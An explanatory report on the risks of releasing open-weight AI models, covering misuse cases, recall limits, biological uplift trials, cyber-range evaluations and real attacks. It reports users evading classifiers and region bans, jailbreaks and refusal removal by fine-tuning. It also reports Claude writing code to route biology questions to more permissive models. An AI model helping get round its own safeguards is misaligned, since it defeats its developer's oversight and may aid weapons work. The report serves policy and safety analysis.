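By then the hackers had got into a handful of the organisations and stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that they had handed continuing access to other teams, and banning an account does not close a back door in someone else's network. But Anthropic had noticed the campaign and could tell the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims would have depended on their own security teams or the intelligence services to detect the intrusions.

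Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain regions.

The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its operator used a type of account whose content the provider doesn't record, which made monitoring much harder. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down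 the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies.

The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had presented the change as a way to avoid needless refusals. Claude also kept helping edit the scientists' research papers, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifier blocked the original request, but the research continued despite the bans.

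In a second case, a researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on avian influenza. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so all of the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. The developer's control reduced the quality of the help but did not prevent it, which is useful if a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

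The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins with medical uses, which the classifiers weren't designed to block. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise intent in such research, and that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to users it has verified. OpenAI already has a special access programme for life scientists. Both depend on knowing who the customer is, which is impossible when anyone can download the model.

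In a weapons case from the same report, detection came even later. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

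All of this is Anthropic's account of its own service. The company benefits if people believe that closed models allow effective monitoring, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But it also reports bans that lasted days and a model that wrote code to get round its own refusals, which a company interested only in advertising would have left out. More importantly, these reports cover only what Anthropic detected. Its monitoring is very good if it banned 832 accounts and missed 100, but not if it missed 10,000, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

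### Taking a model back

OpenAI could roll back its April 2025 GPT-4o update for everyone, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss. At most, it could stop hosting the model, which Casper and colleagues note can make a model much harder to get.

A recall of a released model would fail even if nearly everyone obeyed it. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99.9% of them delete it, a hundred copies remain, and any of the people who kept one can upload the model again. Those people are also likely to include the ones the developer most wanted to delete it.

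The cost of a mistake depends on how long the dangerous version stays in use. As a rough approximation:

total harm = harm per month × months in use

If a developer found a serious problem in a closed model after two months, it could withdraw the model and prevent further harm. An open model with the same problem might remain useful to attackers for three years. If both models caused the same constant amount of harm each month, the open model would cause 18 times as much in total. In practice, the harm it added each month (its marginal risk) would probably fall as other models overtook it.

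Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm already done. The Yemeni group kept its toolkit, and the Chinese hackers still have any data they copied. Withdrawal can limit future harm if the developer discovers the misuse in time.

Permanence benefits honest users. If the library had fine-tuned GPT-4.1, its model would stop working on January 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the date. The library would have to move to a newer model, but by then OpenAI will no longer accept new fine-tuning jobs. A library with its own copy of an open model can use it for as long as the hardware lasts.

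### Between open and closed

Many people use open-weight models on someone else's servers, and the host can then apply most of the controls of a closed service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, for example, explains how customers can fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 on Google's machines. A host could screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model and ban the customer. A banned customer can still download the original weights and start again elsewhere. That is easy with a small model, but someone banned from using a model as large as Kimi K3 would probably have to find another host.

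Customers of a host can't always tell which model is answering or who can read their questions. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the replies as Kimi's. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records on one person. The customer thought he was using a Chinese model, but an American company could see the records. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so the accusation deserves some caution.

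A developer can also release a model in stages, which helps because publishing the weights is the one step it can't reverse. It might start with a small group of testers, then open an API, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. A fine-tuning API can serve as one of these stages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it this way would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once nobody can stop them. But a trial reveals only what people try during it, and an attacker can wait until the weights are published.

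Some technical schemes would let people run part of a model, or a locked version of it, before full release. A split deployment runs some of the model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The model runs more slowly because the two machines have to communicate for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much harder reconstruction is with large models. Another scheme lets the model run only on approved secure hardware, which many smaller developers couldn't afford. A third encrypts the model so that it works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods for this can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 100,000 times as many.

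Developers rarely report staging a release for safety. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of it. Some developers may have done it without saying so.

Keeping a model closed doesn't stop attackers from combining it with an open one. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could do better on harmful tasks with a closed model and a weaker open one than with the open one alone.

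A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it observed Moonshot using fake accounts to collect more than 23 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026, and Alibaba collecting over 151 million. It also says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. If Moonshot used those answers to train K3.1 Pro, some of Claude's abilities are now in weights that neither company can recall.

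## Biological weapons: how much an unrestricted model helps

Besides instructions, someone building a biological weapon needs to obtain materials and equipment, find somewhere to work, carry out delicate procedures by hand, and troubleshoot failures. Frontier developers and the UK and US government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Most of the evidence on how much a model would help comes from closed models, but open-weight models tend to catch up with them within months.

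### What a text model could make easier

A text model helps most with reading and planning. It can explain a scientific paper in plain language, put the stages of a project in order and point out a gap in a plan. When a user describes a failed experiment, it can also suggest likely causes, as often as the user wants. Beginners normally depend on an experienced colleague for this troubleshooting, and someone with violent intentions would have trouble asking one.

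The model can give advice about materials and laboratories, but it can't supply them or do the bench work. Laboratory workers learn much of their skill by watching others and practising. Some of that skill is hard to put into words, and biologists call it tacit knowledge. For example, people learn to recognise healthy cells much better by looking at a few hundred dishes of them than by reading a description.

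A failure in any of these areas can stop the project, so the chance of success is roughly a product:

P(success) = P(materials and equipment) × P(sound plan) × P(execution)

Some invented numbers show why it matters who gets the help. Suppose a novice's three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, which gives him an overall chance of 0.1%. If a model doubles his chance of a sound plan and raises his chance of carrying it out to 7%, his overall chance nearly triples, to 0.28%. A trained scientist might start with chances of 50%, 80% and 50%, or 20% overall. If the model raises her last two figures to 90% and 55%, her overall chance grows by only a quarter, to about 25%.

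The novice's chance of success rises by a far larger factor than the scientist's, but by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with almost 5 for the scientist. Whether novices or scientists add more to the total risk depends on how many of each want to cause mass harm. Novices greatly outnumber trained scientists, but a novice with a model is still very likely to fail.

### What tests on a computer can show

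Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to collect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% on the biology set. The best model scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

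These results show that a model has knowledge that takes people years to acquire, but not that a novice could use it. The experts who write the questions know the technical terms and which details to include. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of when models refuse biology questions, reports that existing biosecurity tests are often small or narrow, and that most don't separate knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe from ordinary research with a possible harmful use.

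Tests of planning and troubleshooting come closer to what an attacker would need. AISI had models write complete laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and graded them on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential part was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory work confirmed that a selection of them could be carried out. On troubleshooting questions in biology, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that combined a photograph with wording a novice might use.

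AISI also ran a study with people, in which non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading odds as probabilities would exaggerate the difference. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the group with models did. That would still be a large effect, but participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

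Models also did worse when a task had many connected parts. AISI found that they could look up the pieces needed for one design task but struggled to complete the whole design, sometimes because they assembled the pieces in the wrong order. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that success in simulated cyberattacks rises fairly predictably as models improve, whereas biological uplift is "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It concludes that no single biology test can serve as the main indicator of risk.

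### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether better advice leads to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. They then worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory,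 in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Participants were given five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three tasks covered the core steps: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measurement skills. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

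The models ran without the safety classifiers that usually screen conversations about biology. The tasks were also harmless, which gave the models little reason to refuse. In this respect the trial reasonably approximates a novice working with an unrestricted model.

Hardly anyone finished the core sequence:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
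| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, those who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the difference on that task was significant, with a P value of 0.025. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of several that Hong and colleagues made, so it is weaker evidence than the P value alone would imply.

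The results for partial progress were somewhat clearer. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the group with models. Participants with models also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner.

The participants' conversations suggest why this early progress didn't lead them to finish the tasks. Models gave usable step-by-step guidance on keeping cells alive, but for the DNA task they often named the wrong sequences or supplies. Participants with models first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching. During the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more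 convinced that a model would have helped them.

### Why the trial leaves the question open

Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so a couple more successes in the first group could have reversed the order. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

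Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. A smaller effect would need a far larger trial. Suppose models raised the completion rate by a factor of 1.4, from p₁ = 6.6% to p₂ = 9.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard formula is:

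people per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This comes to about 1,300 people in each group, some 17 times as many as took part.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the language models may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

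Hong and colleagues directly estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying a 1.4-fold gain across the three tasks would have given almost threefold. The trial makes a very large effect look unlikely, at least for people like the participants using the models of mid-2025.

Conditions in the trial were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of supplies, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Someone starting from nothing would probably do worse. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they stopped after eight weeks, while a determined person could continue for a year. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for advice.

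More than half of the internet group kept cells alive, which surprised the researchers because people usually learn this from a mentor. Critics of open release could fairly see this as a sign that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many biologists assume. Defenders of open release could reply that these novices succeeded without AI, and that nearly everyone still failed at the harder tasks.

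One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. The funders gave input on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance and analysed the data without knowing who was in which group, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding shaped the result.

AISI's laboratory studies point to a larger effect. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavy use and success at the cell task. AISI published no figures with its claim, and the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. No comparable randomised trial with the models of 2026 seems to have appeared, so the best evidence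 from human participants is more than a year behind the technology.

AISI's large effect for written protocols is compatible with the inconclusive result in Boston, because a novice who gets a sound plan from a model still has to carry it out, and most participants in Boston failed at that stage. If carrying out the plan is the main obstacle, newer models will help novices more only to the extent that they get better at guiding the physical work. AISI's results with photographs suggest that they are improving at this.

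### What GLM-5.2 will answer

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is the open-weight model with the most outside testing in biology. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the weights on its own cloud servers, so none of Z.ai's external safeguards applied. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

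Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made the answers less detailed. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it didn't test a version without refusals. It also measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested ability and put GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which were all dual-use (they had both legitimate and harmful applications). Claude refused so often on the hacking test that SaferAI couldn't complete it, but that result doesn't show how the two models compare in biology.

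GLM-5.2 left some of CAISI's questions unanswered but refused none of SaferAI's requests, probably because the two evaluations asked for different things. A dual-use task can look like ordinary science, and a model that refused all such tasks would be useless to biologists.

The refusals matter less for this threat model than the finding on ability, because earlier experiments showed that attackers can remove refusals cheaply while keeping most of a model's skill. If GLM-5.2 is a few months behind in biology, a version without refusals is probably about as far behind. A lag of a few months fits CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2's general ability was about level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

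### The levels developers assign

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide how much protection a closed model needs by judging whom it could help. *BioTIER* summarised their ratings in July 2026:

| Model | Rating | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Protections equivalent to ASL-3 | It could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below the CB-2 threshold | It does not reach the level set for helping experts and for novel weapons |
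| GPT-5.5 | "High" in biology and chemistry | It could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |

These are judgements about what is plausible, and a company may apply the protections as a precaution before it has shown that a model helps anyone. The Boston trial is consistent with that, because the researchers couldn't establish that the models helped participants finish, even though those models had already beaten experts on several written tests.

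The ratings are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that each company assesses its own models against its own thresholds. In November 2026, for example, *Beam Model Technical Report* rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". Its developer compared Beam with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and ran each automated test three times. On several tests it recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, which is good practice because tampering can remove refusals but not wrong answers. Still, a rating of "Limited" for Beam on its developer's scale and "High" for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's doesn't show how much the two models differ in risk.

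Open-weight models may already have reached OpenAI's High level. *BioTIER* describes GPT-5.5's High rating as the continuation of an existing one, so at least one earlier OpenAI model had the same rating. If GPT-5.2 was one such model, and if GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as it is in general, then an open model with High ability has been available since June 2026. Both conditions are plausible, but ability in biology can differ from general ability, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 that would give the company's own assessment.

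### If an open model has the same ability

Developers use these ratings to decide which safeguards a model needs, and most of those safeguards are outside the weights. Such safeguards can make a considerable difference. AISI looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests, in two closed systems released six months apart. Experts needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. With the second, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

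AISI eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the safeguards on a closed model with a High rating are imperfect. An open-weight model with the same ability would have much less protection. *BioTIER* proposes giving users different levels of access, so that scientists can get answers that the public can't, but nobody can enforce this on a model that people have already downloaded.

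AISI says strong safeguards on leading models provide an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. Governments could use that time to improve disease surveillance, for instance, or controls on sensitive materials. An open release with the same ability largely ends the buffer. If open models follow closed ones by a few months, governments have only those months to make such changes, which is very little time.

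People who defend open release can fairly answer that a High rating is a company's cautious judgement about its own product. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit, and anyone who downloads a model still needs materials, a place to work and practical skill. Blocking questions about viruses also hinders vaccine developers. On this view, governments should focus on controlling materials and equipment, which would protect against attackers whatever model they use.

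Critics put more weight on what happens if the cautious judgement is right. An epidemic could kill a very large number of people, so even a small increase in the chance of one would matter, and a trial with 153 people is much too small to detect such an increase. They also note that models keep improving and that a release is permanent. Controls on materials are worth having either way, but they can fail too, so they don't remove this concern.

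The evidence so far supports the critics' concern about planning and troubleshooting better than it supports the claim that novices can now carry out the work. There is less evidence about people with some scientific training, who could use better advice immediately. Hong and colleagues suggest that this ability is one reason trained researchers seem to benefit from AI when the participants in their own study didn't clearly benefit. How much a new release helps any of these people also depends on which models they already have.

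### Models that work with biological sequences

Biological design models are trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Users can ask them to predict how changing a sequence would affect its function, or to propose a new sequence with a desired property. Scientists use them to study genetic diseases and to design enzymes and medicines. Most can't hold a conversation or guide a beginner through an experiment, so they mainly help people who already know what to ask for and have a laboratory to test the result.

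Refusal has little meaning for a model that only reads and writes biological sequences, so developers of open-weight design models have relied mainly on filtering training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025. The company EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, along with sequences from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins.

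Later fine-tuning has partly undone this protection. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had withheld. The model recovered some of the missing predictive ability, though on one test its predictions were still only a little better than chance. Maiwald and colleagues' experiments with filtered protein models also suggest that fine-tuning can partly reverse filtering. But recovering a score on a prediction task is much less than producing a working design, and neither result shows that anyone could make a dangerous organism.

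General-purpose models are beginning to do some of this work too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic's closed Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants in a test of designing biological sequences, and around the 90th percentile in the prediction part of the test. If open-weight models become as capable, one downloaded model could both propose a sequence and explain the result to someone who would struggle to use a specialised tool.

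## Cyberattacks, fraud and abuse imagery

Most of the novices in the Boston trial failed when they had to carry out a plan by hand. But hackers, fraudsters and people who make abuse imagery can do nearly all of their work on a computer. A model can also do much of it for them. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it act, can run a program, read the error message and try something else.

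Attackers can also retry quickly. A program written to exploit a software flaw often works or fails within seconds, and the attacker can usually tell whether it worked, whereas a failed laboratory procedure can set a beginner back by weeks.

Hacking skills are as useful to defenders as to attackers. Many companies pay for penetration tests, in which security experts break into a client's network with permission and report what they find. A model asked to help with such a test can't check that the client agreed to it. Scam messages raise a similar problem, since a convincing one looks just like a real letter from a bank. Abuse imagery doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has a legitimate reason to make it.

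### How far open models trail at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. The researchers used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in a website. They sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen call for a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task.

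GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, even on the hardest tasks. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The researchers also used a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to copying out its data, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this range as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has trouble managing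 a long project.

Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Tests by CAISI, a US government body, are consistent with this. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model solved 40% of a standard set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It also trailed Opus 4, which was then more than five months old.

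The open models were cheaper to run. Using the full allowance of 100 million tokens in one attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ.

A low price per attempt helps an attacker only if some attempts succeed:

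expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

An attacker could make about 70 attempts at the range with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step. The saving is more useful on the narrow tasks. On the ones both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

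### Kimi K3's one success in ten

AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
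| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The score counts progress through 16 milestones, according to TechInformed. The last is a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

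Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 0.3% to 45%. Its average of 17 steps doesn't mean it usually got halfway, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. An attacker who can make many attempts can still succeed with an unreliable model.

The institutes switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have these safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would find it much harder to use that ability. The institutes did not need to do this for Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network.

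Kimi K3 is oddly far behind the frontier at writing exploits, given that it came much closer on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on Claude's answers, it would have seen few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. This is speculation, and neither institute tested it. If it is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to developers who copy those models.

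They may not slow it for long. Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in AISI's tests of April 2026. An open-weight model completed it about three months later, though much less reliably than the closed models that now succeed in six or seven out of ten attempts. Neither institute seems to have published a test of the newer, filtered K3.1 Pro.

### What the simulations leave out

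The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. AISI deliberately built a route through the network and gave the models network access at the start. Nobody watches for intruders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

If defenders have a chance d of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of n steps, then:

P(attack goes unnoticed) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each one, 19% of attacks would go undetected. With a 20% chance per step, fewer than one in a thousand would. Even mediocre defenders could therefore stop most long attacks, as long as someone acts on the alarms.

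But an attacker can try many targets. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on undefended networks, and defenders stop 81% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The model then succeeds about 2% of the time, so an attacker who tries 200 similar networks would break into about four. That would satisfy a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs, even though each company might reasonably regard its own 2% risk as low.

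AISI has since built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), both closed OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

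Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but still no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. It is small and has no real users. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also only had to obtain one administrator's credentials, whereas a real attacker might need to find valuable data and get it out.

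Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test had no defenders, but this doesn't make it much less realistic for organisations without a capable security team.

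If the 4-to-7-month lag held, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy by mid-2027. AISI cautions that its July figures don't predict whether open models will match the closed models' recent jumps in ability, and Kimi K3's exploit scores are a reason to take that seriously.

### When there are few refusals to remove

Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning has little effect if the model rarely refuses. If a model already complies with 95% of requests for help with hacking, removing its remaining refusals makes useful answers at most about 5% more common. For a model that complies with 1% of dangerous biology requests, the same change could make useful answers up to 100 times as common.

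Current open-weight models seem to be much closer to the first case. AISI says safeguards barely interfered with its tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but the researchers overcame this by asking again a few times. gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests. This makes sense, since developers want to sell to security teams and most requests for this kind of help are legitimate.

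Open models differ in how easily users can manipulate them. F5, which sells security products, scores models on their resistance to common jailbreaks and similar attacks. In July 2026 it gave 81 to a large Qwen3.5 model, 74 to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 47 to GLM-5.2, while the closed Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93. The index covers many kinds of harmful request, so its scores are only weak evidence of how models handle hacking requests. Still, fine-tuning would probably save an attacker more trouble with the Qwen model than with GLM-5.2. Refusals in one open model offer little protection if an equally capable one lacks them, because an attacker who is free to choose can use the more permissive one.

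Fine-tuning could also make a model better at hacking, but gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI tried this. K3.1 Pro might be an exception because Moonshot filtered out cybersecurity material late in training, and an attacker could try to put some of it back. The attacker could expect to recover at most the ability that the filtering removed, which was modest by Moonshot's own figures.

For hacking, the argument against open release hardly depends on its first two premises. Even if nobody fine-tunes the model, a critic can still object to its release because it already helps attackers and the developer can't withdraw it. Better tamper resistance wouldn't answer this objection unless developers first trained their models to refuse much more hacking work, which would make the models less useful to people who defend networks.

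### Confirmed attacks

Attackers already use open-weight models to break into real networks. Many of the known cases involve ARTEX, a free penetration testing program that a Chinese developer published in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX sends it to an outside model and runs the commands the model returns. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August 2026. DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers have examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their low price and the absence of visible safeguards when users present the work as penetration testing.

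The best-documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. At least nine banks were reported as targets, though not all of them necessarily lost data. The security company CrowdStrike found that the suspect may be a single 26-year-old, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. He also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and had it write him a résumé that included personal details.

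CrowdStrike has linked ARTEX and DeepSeek to espionage as well. A group it calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations from mid-October, including foreign ministries and semiconductor companies, and attacked entities in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. It broke into some of them and installed malware. By comparison, the campaign that Anthropic detected on Claude in 2025 had about 30 targets. But CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions a second commercial model alongside DeepSeek, so the group's speed can't be attributed to the open model alone.

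A case from May 2026 shows how much the human can still contribute. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker after his DeepSeek agent accidentally made them public. He had attacked more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by hand. The agent chose its own targets, downloaded attack code that other people had published and tried it out, but it never got in because the systems it found lacked the settings that the attacks required. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

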